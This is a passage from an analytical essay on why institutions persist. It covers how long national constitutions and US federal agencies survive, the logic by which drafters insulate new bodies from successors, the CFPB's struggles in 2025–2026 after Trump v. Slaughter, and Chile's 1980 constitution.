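The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, calls institutions "almost by definition persistent". An old rule's survival is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation of why it lasted. To test an explanation usefully, researchers would have to trace what happened while the rule survived.

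Suppose 40 provinces set up public contracts commissions in different years. Every year, researchers record attempts to repeal each commission's powers, its inflation-adjusted budget, the share of contracts awarded by competitive bidding, and how much contractors spend on lobbying and political donations.

If increasing returns help keep a commission in place, attempts to repeal it should become rarer and less successful as it ages, especially where many companies have invested in learning to bid. Some commissions may last only because no hostile party has won power, so researchers would need to compare provinces with similar governments. An accidental delay would provide a better test. If a flood postponed the start of bidding in a few provinces, their commissions should have fewer defenders several years later and be easier to repeal than those elsewhere.

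If Acemoglu and Robinson's account is right, contractors' political spending should instead jump soon after a commission opens, while the share of contracts awarded competitively barely changes. The jump should be largest where contracts are most profitable. If gradual change is the main process, competitive bidding should increase at first and then decline over several years, as exemptions accumulate or the budget shrinks. More than one pattern could appear in the same province, for example if contractors paid politicians to add the exemptions.

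Researchers seldom have 40 comparable cases. Pierson acknowledges that theories about long sequences of events usually involve too many variables and too few countries, and suggests examining the intermediate stages of each case as well as the outcome. Informal power is especially hard to measure because people hide bribes and threats. It may even become less visible as it grows. In John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley, which Pierson cites, long domination made open conflict largely unnecessary. If ten years pass without anyone trying to repeal a commission's powers or lobbying against them, contractors may have accepted competitive bidding, or they may control the commission so firmly that they have no reason to object. Researchers would have to examine who wins the contracts and at what price to find out which.

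## How long constitutions and agencies last

If people come to depend on a rule as it ages, its hazard rate should fall. National constitutions are the best test of this because they are public and clearly dated, and researchers have catalogued nearly all of them since 1789. Research on how long government agencies survive mainly covers the United States.

### How researchers count constitutions

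*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers the constitutional history of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. It counts 792 constitutions, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended, and 192 were still in force.

Elkins and his co-authors count a constitution as ended when a new, interim or reinstated one replaces it, or when the government formally suspends it. An amendment doesn't end it. A change counts as an amendment if its makers follow the existing constitution's rules for changing it. This has some odd results. South Korea overhauled its constitution for each of its six republics by amending the old one, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Japan's 1946 constitution also went through the old amendment procedure, but they count it as new.

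On the whole, though, the distinction between amending a constitution and replacing it seems to work. In a comparison of texts on 92 features, a constitution after a year of amendments was almost the same as before (a correlation of 0.98), while a replacement resembled its predecessor much less (0.53).

The data are in whole calendar years and leave out the few constitutions that began and ended within the same year, so the figures miss the fastest failures.

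### Seventeen, nineteen or nine years?

The 2007 paper gives a mean lifespan of 17 years and estimates that half of all constitutions end by age 18. A few constitutions last two centuries, which would usually pull the mean above the median. One possible reason the mean is lower here is that it counts constitutions still in force only up to their present age, while the median comes from a survival curve that allows for the years they may have left.

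The median lifespan of a national constitution is 19 years in Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, although the publisher's description gives it as nine. The University of Illinois's Cline Center has the same description with "nineteen" in place of "nine", and the book's conclusion notes that the predicted life expectancy matches the 19 years after which Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire. The "nine" is probably a misprint, but it could be left over from earlier work, since Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) reported a median of eight years in a draft of their paper.

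A median of 19 years is easy to turn into a yearly risk if that risk never changes. If h is the hazard rate, half of all constitutions survive 19 years when

(1 − h)¹⁹ = 0.5

which gives h = 0.036, or about 3.6 per cent a year. The results of this simple assumption are close to the estimates in the 2007 paper:

| Age | Share alive with a constant risk of 3.6% | Share alive as estimated by Elkins and colleagues |
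|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 93% | about 93% |
| 18 years | 52% | about 50% |
| 50 years | 16% | 19% in one passage, 25% in another |

So a constitution that has lasted 20 years doesn't seem to be much safer than a new one, though the detailed estimates show that the risk varies somewhat with age. In the 2007 paper, the risk peaks at around age ten and again at around 35, and constitutions don't become firmly established until almost 50. In the book, the risk peaks only once. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins 2009) quotes the book's figures of about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions at age 15, falling to about 20 per 1,000 at age 50, and compares this with divorce in Norway, where the risk for couples who married in 1980 peaked after six years.

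The book's figures are hard to reconcile. If the yearly risk never exceeds 2.7 per cent, at least 59 per cent of constitutions should still be in force after 19 years, and it would take about 25 years for half of them to end. The lower rates may describe a typical constitution in a statistical model rather than all constitutions, but Elkins doesn't explain the gap in his post. In both versions of the curve, the risk peaks around a decade or more after adoption and doesn't fall steeply afterwards.

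Ginsburg and Melton found that only 14 of about 900 constitutions had lasted 100 years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). This proportion understates a constitution's chances of lasting a century, because many of the others were still in force but less than 100 years old.

### Latin America's many constitutions

Latin America has produced almost a third of the world's constitutions. According to Elkins and his co-authors, the region's constitutions last 12.4 years on average, compared with 10.2 in Africa, 19 in Asia and 32 in Western Europe.

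Other researchers get much higher figures for the same region. Negretto (2011), in *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, counts 193 constitutions in Latin America since independence, or 10.7 per country, and gives a mean lifespan of 28.7 years. Most of these countries became independent in the early nineteenth century, so 10.7 constitutions each would last only about 17 years on average. Negretto probably averaged lifespans within each country, then across countries. With that method, a country with three long-lived constitutions counts as much as the Dominican Republic, which by one count has had 33.

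The same problem may affect the newest figures. *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (Jones 2025) reports that 289 constitutions in Latin America and the Caribbean lasted a mean of 15.18 years, but it also gives means of 17.86 years for those written before 1945 and 30.78 for those written since. A simple average of all the constitutions can't be lower than the averages for both periods, so Jones too seems to have averaged by country. His later period also includes Caribbean states that became independent after the war and have never replaced their first constitution. The slowdown in new constitutions he describes is probably real in countries such as Costa Rica, which had nine before the war and has had one since, but its size is uncertain.

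Negretto studies why politicians replace a constitution when they could amend it. From 1900 to 1977, almost half of the replacements and amendments that elected assemblies passed were part of a transition to democracy. After 1978, most followed a shift in power between parties or a government's failure to provide what voters wanted. He argues that politicians are more likely to replace a constitution when institutional crises are frequent and when amendments and court rulings can't deliver the change. Western European countries replace their constitutions less often than Latin American countries but amend them more often, even after he adjusts for Western European constitutions lasting longer.

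### Inclusion, flexibility and specificity

Elkins and his co-authors think constitutions usually end because a president or prime minister wants to do something the constitution forbids. Getúlio Vargas, for example, could not stand for re-election under Brazil's 1934 constitution, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. In their book, they link survival to three design features: inclusion, flexibility and specificity.

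Inclusion is the extent to which different groups take part in writing and approving the constitution. No court can physically stop a determined president, so enforcement depends on many people recognising a violation and resisting it together. They are more likely to do this if they know the text and feel that it is theirs. The book estimates a life expectancy of 14 years for the least inclusive constitutions and 69 for the most inclusive. The 2007 paper uses a narrower measure, whether a referendum or an elected convention had to approve the text. This requirement was associated with longer-lived constitutions in democracies. In the least democratic states, it was associated with a yearly risk of the constitution ending that was about 40 per cent higher, evidently because a referendum held by a dictator doesn't persuade many people to defend the result.

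In the paper, flexibility has the largest effect on how long a constitution lasts. A flexible constitution can adapt through amendments or new interpretations by judges. A constitution that was fairly easy to amend (one standard deviation above the average) had a 70 per cent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 per cent for one that was fairly hard to amend (one standard deviation below). Constitutions that let courts review whether laws were constitutional had a 43 per cent lower risk of ending each year. But ease of amendment depends on party politics as well as the written procedure. Negretto notes that a strict procedure was no obstacle in Mexico when one party dominated, and that Ecuador's many parties could make even a flexible procedure hard to use.

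Specificity is the range of subjects a constitution covers and how much detail it gives on each. Elkins and his co-authors found that long constitutions tend to last longer. They had originally expected the opposite, because detailed promises leave a government less room to act. In the book they suggest that drafters who spell things out settle more of their disagreements in advance, and that people who have invested more in a bargain are less willing to abandon it. This explanation is plausible, but they adopted it after seeing the result, so the same data can't be used to test it independently.

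New Hampshire's two constitutions, which Lawrence Friedman compares in *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (2014), are a small example of all three features. After the royal governor left in 1775, the colonial assembly turned itself into a house of representatives. On 5 January 1776 it adopted a very short constitution without asking voters to approve it or providing any way to amend it. This constitution was meant to last until the conflict with Britain was over. Work on a replacement began in 1778. Voters in town meetings rejected several drafts before approving a much more detailed one, which took effect in June 1784 and required the state to ask voters regularly about revising it. The first constitution lasted eight years, and the second is still in force.

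Friedman calls his comparison a thought experiment. The first constitution was a wartime measure and the second came with peace, so design may not fully explain their different outcomes. The United States Constitution also fits the theory poorly. A small elite wrote it, it is short, and it is among the hardest in the world to amend, yet it has outlasted almost all the others. Judges have probably supplied much of the flexibility that its amendment procedure lacks.

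### Do stable countries choose different designs?

The book's chapter *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality* calls the effect of good design on constitutions' survival almost as dramatic as that of motorcycle helmets, which reduce deaths by 39 per cent. But countries whose politicians trust each other may be more likely to write inclusive and flexible constitutions, just as careful riders may be more likely to wear helmets, so design may not explain all of the effect.

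Suppose there are 50 calm countries, where a constitution has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, and 50 turbulent ones, where the chance is 6 per cent. Flexibility doesn't affect the risk in either group. If 40 of the calm countries and ten of the turbulent ones choose a flexible constitution, and the rest choose a rigid one, the average risk in the first year is 2.8 per cent for flexible constitutions and 5.2 per cent for rigid ones. A researcher who didn't know which countries were calm would conclude that flexibility had cut the risk almost in half.

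The average risk in this example also falls, from 3.4 per cent in year 15 to 2.4 per cent in year 50, because constitutions in the turbulent countries end, although no constitution becomes safer. The book's figures fall by about the same proportion between those ages.

Elkins and his co-authors try to deal with this by controlling for wealth, ethnic divisions, democracy, the age of the state, wars and coups. To measure flexibility, they estimate how much each type of amendment procedure raises the chance of an amendment when other conditions are average. They don't use a simple count of amendments, because a country where politicians cooperate will amend its constitution more often. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) adds geography, diversity and historical legacies to the model.

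These controls help, but nobody has a good measure of trust between rival parties, and that trust could affect both the choice of amendment procedure and the constitution's survival. The estimated effect of flexibility is so large that some of it is probably causal. Still, a drafter in a turbulent country shouldn't expect an easy amendment procedure to raise a constitution's chance of lasting 50 years from 13 to 70 per cent.

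Part of the effect also follows from the definition of death, which counts replacing a constitution but not amending it. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that let them run again. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through the legislature, so they had new constitutions written. All five countries relaxed their limits on presidents, but only the constitutions of Peru and Venezuela are counted as having died.

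### Are government agencies immortal?

Political scientists long thought that agencies hardly ever came to an end. Their main evidence was Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that of 175 organisations within American federal departments in 1923, 148 (85 per cent) still existed in 1973. Their risk of ending was therefore about 0.3 per cent a year, less than a tenth of the risk for constitutions.

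David Lewis reached a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), finding that 62 per cent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period. If agencies were created at a steady pace and their risk of closure stayed constant, that risk would be roughly 4 to 5 per cent a year, slightly higher than the 3.6 per cent for constitutions. Lewis identified political turnover as one of the main causes, since an agency is more likely to be closed when its creators' opponents take power.

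Most of the gap comes from how the two studies chose their agencies. Kaufman's 1923 list included only organisations that still existed that year, some of them more than a century old. He also missed every organisation that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. The Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Depression, opened in 1935 and closed in 1943, so it appears on neither of his lists. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he could count the ones that closed early.

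The two studies also covered different kinds of agencies. Kaufman looked at agencies within the established departments, while many of those in Lewis's study were newer and had weaker legal foundations, because presidents and department heads can create agencies without a statute.

Estimates of how long agencies last also depend on how researchers classify reorganisations. President Truman abolished the Social Security Board in 1946 and gave its work to a new Social Security Administration, which continued paying pensions. A researcher could record this as the end of an eleven-year-old agency or as a change of name and management.

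Lewis's figure is the better guide for anyone setting up a new body, because Kaufman's organisations had already passed tests that a new body has not. Kaufman's figure is more relevant to a government that wants to close an old body, though even old bodies don't always survive. In 1995, Congress abolished the 108-year-old Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory commission.

### The years of greatest danger

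Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that an agency's risk of closure rises for several years after its creation, peaks and then declines. They argue that this happens because politicians learn about an agency mainly from its failures, which are rare. Politicians therefore need some time to decide that a new agency is a mistake, but if years pass without serious trouble, they have less and less reason to close it. Tight budgets raise the risk of closure, because an agency must then justify its cost.

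Emergency agencies follow a less regular pattern. In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010), Arjen Boin, Sanneke Kuipers and Marco Steenbergen studied about 60 organisations of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. They found that design features were related to survival, but that the effects of these features changed as the organisations aged. A feature that helps an agency through its early years may therefore not protect it later.

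New Deal agencies varied widely in how long they lasted. The Civil Works Administration created about four million temporary jobs in the winter of 1933–34 and closed within months. The National Recovery Administration, which supervised codes of fair competition for industry, lost its legal basis in 1935 when the Supreme Court struck down the main part of its founding law. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, are still operating more than 90 years later. The jobs programme met a temporary need, while investors and depositors want protection in good times as well. An agency created in a crisis can clearly last. It is harder to say whether starting in a crisis lowers its odds of survival, because the study by Boin and colleagues had no comparison group of agencies created in calm years. The study does avoid some of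 the selection problem in research on constitutions, since all the agencies were in the same country and started within a few years of each other.

An interim government that leaves after 18 months will be out of power during the years when its constitution and agencies are most likely to be replaced or abolished. At an annual risk of 3.6 per cent, a constitution has an 83 per cent chance of surviving five years and a 69 per cent chance of surviving ten. Ordinary decrees can disappear much faster. Bangladesh's parliament discarded 17 per cent of the interim government's ordinances within about a month, while it would take about five years to lose the same share of constitutions at 3.6 per cent a year.

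Shocks can also raise a constitution's risk of ending at any age. In the 2007 paper, a coup more than doubles the yearly risk, defeat in war raises it by about half, and each new constitution in a neighbouring country raises it by about 12 per cent. More than half of all constitutions survive even major crises, but old ones can still be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

### Alive on paper

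The number of constitutions a country has had can be a misleading measure of how much its politics has changed. Augusto Pinochet's military government wrote Chile's 1980 constitution to make its rule permanent. Chile became a democracy in 1990, and elected governments have since amended the text heavily, but it is still in force and counts as one long-lived constitution. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions by the time of the 2007 paper, under governments that Elkins and his co-authors describe as consistently authoritarian.

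A constitution's survival doesn't mean that the government obeys it. *The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023) compares constitutional rules with what governments do in four areas: property rights and the rule of law, political rights, civil rights, and basic human rights. A constitution can score badly in all four and still last for decades, perhaps because a ruler who ignores it has no need to replace it. Researchers would need a similar measure for agencies, covering budgets, dismissals and decisions against the government, to tell whether those that outlived their founders could still do their intended work.

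## How drafters protect a new body from their successors

Politicians are most likely to close a new agency some years after its creation, when its founders have often left office. Founders who expect this can insulate the agency with features such as fixed terms and separate funding, which make it harder for later governments to control. But insulation also limits the founders while they govern, so they need a reason to accept it.

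### Why governments limit their own power

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe starts from the fact that nobody in a democracy owns public authority. A group that controls an agency today may lose it to its opponents at the next election, and it can't sue them for changing the policy. Moe argues that groups facing this uncertainty prefer an agency that nobody, including themselves, can easily control. They write detailed mandates, insist on professional staff and leave political appointees little to decide. The resulting agency is often clumsier than one designed only to do its job well.

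Opponents of a new agency usually have enough votes to influence its design too, and they want it to be weak. American unions wanted the Labor Department to run workplace safety. Business groups resisted, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave appeals to a separate commission and research to another department. A flaw that later looks like the result of haste may therefore be a concession made to win votes.

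Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explain in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) how legislators can influence an agency after they have stopped watching it. Legislators can't foresee every decision, but they can specify who must receive notice of a proposal, what evidence the agency has to consider and who can challenge the result in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Environmental groups can use these studies to organise opposition, and can sue if an agency skips one. They can do this even under a government that dislikes them.

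Tom Ginsburg applies similar reasoning to courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). He calls a strong constitutional court a form of insurance, because drafters who might lose elections can use it to challenge the winner. Drafters who expect to govern alone want a weak court. South Korea wrote its 1987 constitution when several rival leaders had a realistic chance of becoming president, and it created a court that citizens could petition directly. In Mongolia, the former communists dominated the assembly that wrote the 1992 constitution, and that constitution let parliament reject some of the court's rulings. Ginsburg's argument rests mainly on these two countries and Taiwan, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

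### When the insurance is worth its price

Suppose a party has a probability p of losing power. If it loses with no independent body to protect it, it suffers a loss L. If it stays in power with such a body in place, the body's constraints cost it C. Without the body, the party expects to lose pL. With a body that protects it fully in opposition, it pays C only if it stays in power, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. It should support the body when

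pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

With L = 10 and C = 5, a party supports the body if its chance of losing is above 5/15, or one third. A party with a 50 per cent chance of losing expects a loss of 5 without the body and 2.5 with it, so it supports the body. A party with a secure majority and a 10 per cent chance of losing expects a loss of 1 without the body and 4.5 with it, so it refuses.

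The Awami League's behaviour in Bangladesh fits this well. In 2011, when it had a large majority, it abolished the caretaker governments it had demanded in opposition. It lost power 13 years later. A party acts on its own estimate of its chance of staying in power, and a large majority can make that estimate too optimistic.

An interim government that doesn't plan to stand for election is almost certain to lose power, so p is close to 1 and it has strong reason to favour an independent commission. But its support is weak evidence that the commission will last, because the next government will make its own calculation. The best time to get the parties' agreement is before the election. If three parties have equal chances of winning, each has a two-thirds chance of losing, well above the threshold in this example. The agreement also has to bind them before the result is known, and the BNP's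 signature on the July Charter did not bind the party.

A party's trust in its rivals also changes the calculation. If a party would always obey the body but expects its rivals to ignore it half the time, the body prevents only half of the loss, and the threshold rises to 5 / (5 + 5), or one half. If the party expects rivals to obey only a fifth of the time, it needs a 71 per cent chance of losing before the body is worth having. Countries where parties trust each other least may therefore have the most trouble agreeing to independent bodies, even though they may need them most.

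### The tools and how they fail

Fixed terms let members outlast the government that appointed them, and staggered terms prevent a successor from replacing everyone at once. But a term protects only someone already in the post. A successor can leave a seat empty or appoint an acting head who has no fixed term.

Seats reserved for different parties have the same weakness. No more than three of the SEC's five members may belong to one party, and the same limit applies to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. This stops a president from appointing a fourth member of his own party but doesn't force him to appoint anyone from another. The Block's *Senate panel advances Trump’s SEC nominees Johnson and Levine to full Senate* (2026) reports complaints from lawmakers that neither regulator had a full bipartisan commission. On 1 December a Senate committee backed a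 Democrat and a Republican for the SEC by 24 votes to 0, but the president would generally have to nominate them again if the full Senate didn't vote before January.

Supermajority rules can give minority members real power. The president's party normally holds a bare majority on an American commission, so requiring more than that for a decision gives the other party a veto. The disadvantage is deadlock, which benefits anyone who wants the commission not to act. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes to act and can have no more than three members from one party, and tied votes have often stopped its investigations.

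A quorum rule, which sets how many members must be present for a decision, also helps anyone who wants the body not to act. In January 2025, President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left the Board with two members when it needed three to decide cases.

Separate funding protects an agency from a legislature that wants to underfund it. It works less well if the successor controls the person who requests the money or the body that approves the budget, such as the SEC in the PCAOB's case. Limits on dismissal help only if a court will enforce them, and a fired official may wait more than a year for a final ruling.

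Most of the other tools therefore depend on courts, but courts can act only when somebody sues, and a successor may appoint new judges. Courts are also much better at stopping an agency from acting than at making it work hard. Similarly, procedural rules usually require an agency to ask for comments before it issues a regulation, but not before it stops inspecting banks. An agency may also avoid the procedure. A senator complained in 2026 that the SEC had given tokenised securities (shares and bonds recorded on a blockchain) five years of relief from its rules without asking for comments. Steven Levine, the Republican nominee, replied that Congress had given the agency the power to make exemptions.

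### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, it gave the bureau some of the strongest protection from political control that it has given any agency. The CFPB took over consumer protection work from several other agencies. It had a single director with a five-year term, and the president could dismiss the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Its money came from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a legal cap, so it didn't need Congress to approve its funding each year.

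Opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau first tried to block the appointment of its director. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would confirm no one until Congress changed the Bureau's structure, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013.

In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court then removed the limit on dismissal but left the Bureau in place, holding by 5 votes to 4 that Congress couldn't protect a single director who held so much executive power. Joe Biden was the first new president to benefit, when Trump's director resigned at Biden's request in January 2021. Trump fired Biden's director four years later. In 2024 the Court upheld the Bureau's separate funding by 7 votes to 2.

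In February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director. Vought had helped write a conservative plan that called for abolishing the Bureau. He told the staff to stop work, and in April about 1,400 of them received layoff notices that would have left roughly 200 (KIOS, *1 year into Trump's second term, a consumer watchdog agency*, 2026). The employees' union had already sued. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a March 2025 injunction and blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of the workforce (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). In July the Bureau and the union agreed to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

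Separate funding did not fully protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In July 2025 Congress cut the CFPB's funding cap nearly in half through a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority if its provisions affect the federal budget. The cut qualified because the CFPB's money comes from the Federal Reserve, which sends its surplus to the Treasury. The Senate had removed a clause from the same bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Companies fund the PCAOB through a fee, so a simple majority could not abolish it this way.

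The other weakness was that the director had to ask for the money. By law, the Bureau's money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In November 2025 the Bureau told a court that it expected to run out of money early in 2026, because the Justice Department took "earnings" to mean profits and the Federal Reserve was making losses. Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB’s Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* describes that argument. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected it in December, relying on dictionaries that define earnings as revenue and noting that the Federal Reserve Act uses "net earnings" for profits. Consumer Finance Monitor's *District Court Refuses to Modify Preliminary Injunction Against CFPB* (2025) disagrees with her reading. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group that opposed Vought, argued that his reading could cut off the Bureau's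 money in an economic shock, when people needed it most.

In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila, in a separate case, also ruled against Vought. He ordered the Bureau to keep requesting whatever funding its director thought reasonably necessary for its legal duties, according to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026), so the director still decides how much the Bureau needs. The Bureau appealed on 11 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila’s Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026).

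The courts kept the Bureau open but couldn't make it do its former work. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a 1 December 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. The Bureau had started one new case, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40 per cent of the staff had left by July 2026 through retirement and voluntary departures, which an injunction against layoffs doesn't prevent. The Bureau also cancelled an order requiring Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees, according to Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*.

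The Bureau's leaders say the changes reduce the burden of regulation and respect the legal limits on its authority. A president can reasonably choose different priorities, and fewer cases don't by themselves prove that consumers are worse off. But the Bureau didn't answer GAO's questions about trends in its supervision, which makes the changes harder to judge.

The drafters of 2010 planned more carefully for a hostile Congress than for a hostile director, and their design may now create a problem for the Bureau's supporters. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but they can't easily use a yearly appropriation to pressure the Bureau's leaders because the Bureau doesn't depend on one. A new director could also end the freeze on layoffs. Mark Paoletta replaced Vought as acting director on 1 August, and a Senate committee approved Brian Johnson as permanent director on 17 September by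 13 votes to 11, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026).

The Dodd-Frank Act also lets state attorneys general enforce much of the same consumer law as the Bureau, and this part of the 2010 design has been less vulnerable to a change of director. The law firm Ballard Spahr argues in *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) that state officials and private lawyers are taking over cases the Bureau has abandoned. The firm has a commercial reason to tell financial companies that they still need lawyers, and state enforcement varies widely. Still, a president who controls the Bureau can't order a state attorney general to drop a case.

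### What Trump v. Slaughter left of dismissal protection

The 2020 ruling concerned a single director, and many lawyers thought multimember commissions were safer. They relied mainly on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had given the FTC five members with seven-year terms, and presidents could remove them only for the same three reasons that later applied to the CFPB's director. The Court upheld this limit because it considered the FTC's work to be mainly like that of a court or a legislature.

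In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, leaving two Republicans. He accused neither of misconduct. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the dismissal letters said only that their continued service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement and an appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court did so and agreed to decide the case itself.

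On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by 6 votes to 3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him and he must be able to dismiss them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court understood executive power to include making binding regulations, deciding cases inside the agency and suing on behalf of the United States. Dozens of commissions do at least one of these things, so their members have probably lost their protection too, though the Court formally decided only the FTC's case.

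The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld limits on removing its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". In *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, Bomboy (2026) calls that ruling narrow and says the administration had failed to give the governor a chance to argue her case. Dissenting in *Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should escape the rule.

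Congress may still be able to protect bodies that don't use executive power. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as saying that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A body that only investigates and reports to Congress might qualify, but one that fines companies almost certainly would not. The Court also left open whether a president can directly fire lower officials whom an agency's leaders appoint.

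The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum, require a supermajority vote, or make more appointments subject to the Senate's consent. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, so the controls that McCubbins and his co-authors described now matter more. But all of these controls make it harder for an agency to act, and none could have made the CFPB bring more cases.

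Congress could also take back some of the powers it gave these commissions. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Congress might never have granted them without the limits on dismissal that the Court has now removed. But removing those limits made the powers harder to take back. Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto any law reducing his new control, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

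### Chile's 1980 constitution

Chile's military rulers combined several ways of restricting later governments. Augusto Pinochet's government held a referendum on its constitution in September 1980, without an electoral register or a free campaign against it, and announced that 67 per cent had voted in favour. The constitution provided for appointed senators, prevented future presidents from freely dismissing the heads of the armed forces, and required special majorities for important laws and constitutional amendments.

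Chile's 1980 constitution also gave Pinochet eight years in office, followed by a vote on whether he should stay for another eight. In 1985 the Constitutional Tribunal, which the generals had created, limited their control over this vote by ruling that an electoral court had to oversee it. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), Robert Barros argues that the heads of the military branches had accepted such limits partly to stop any one of them from dominating the others. Pinochet lost the vote in October 1988, with about 56 per cent against him.

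His government now knew it would leave office and spent its last 17 months adding protections, as the insurance condition would predict. It made the central bank independent and introduced an electoral system with two seats in each district. The leading list of candidates won both only if it had at least twice as many votes as the next list. With two main lists, the right could therefore win half of a district's seats with little more than a third of the vote.

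Chileans removed these protections gradually. In 1989 the government and opposition agreed on amendments that added elected senators, and voters approved them in a referendum. Elected governments abolished the appointed senators in 2005, let the president dismiss the military commanders, and replaced the electoral system in 2015. A law that gave the armed forces a tenth of the state copper company's export revenue lasted until 2019. The special majorities slowed these changes because the right had enough seats to block them, though it eventually agreed to many. The appointed senators remained for 15 years after the return to democracy, long enough to protect the old regime's supporters when they had most to fear.

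Protests in Chile in 2019 led to a vote the next year in which 78 per cent of those voting wanted a new constitution. The right had too few seats in the elected convention to block anything, and 62 per cent of voters rejected the convention's draft in September 2022. A new council then wrote a second draft. This time the right had enough seats to pass articles alone, and about 56 per cent of voters rejected that draft in December 2023.

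Chileans could have replaced Pinochet's constitution by a simple majority in either vote, so its special majorities didn't save it. Voters had many reasons for rejecting the drafts, but both times one side had been able to write the text without the other's consent. The constitution also survived partly because amendments had already removed many of the features that its drafters wanted to protect and its critics most disliked, so voters had less to gain from starting again. In 2022 Congress had also lowered the majority needed for amendments to four-sevenths.

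### Is it fair to bind successors?

After Chileans elected a government in December 1989, senators chosen under the dictatorship could help block its laws. Few people would defend that arrangement, but the objection to it also applies when elected drafters bind their successors. Later voters didn't agree to the rule, may know more than the drafters did, and have the same right to govern themselves. An interim government has an even weaker claim to bind them. Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter* makes a related argument about officials whom no elected president can remove, although those limits on dismissal were themselves written by elected Congresses and signed by elected presidents.

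In an influential reply, *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Stephen Holmes argues that some limits make democratic choice possible. A majority can't form, or change its mind, without elections, free speech and some way to remove the government. A rule against postponing elections takes a choice away from the present government but protects the choices of future voters.

Jon Elster helped popularize this idea by comparing it to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. He withdrew much of the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) because constitution writers are usually trying to bind other people. His doubt seems right for rules that protect a particular policy or group, such as Pinochet's appointed senators. It applies much less to an independent election commission, which helps whichever party is in opposition.

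Many bodies fall between these two. The CFPB doesn't protect elections, but its drafters left their successors much freer than Pinochet did, because Congress can abolish it with an ordinary law. Even electoral rules can favour the people who write them, as Chile's two-seat districts did.

Drafters can also delay a change without forbidding it. Sweden's parliament must normally approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the votes. This keeps a government from rewriting the rules in one term to stay in power, and it lets voters who dislike the plan elect a parliament that will reject it.

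## Rules meant to expire

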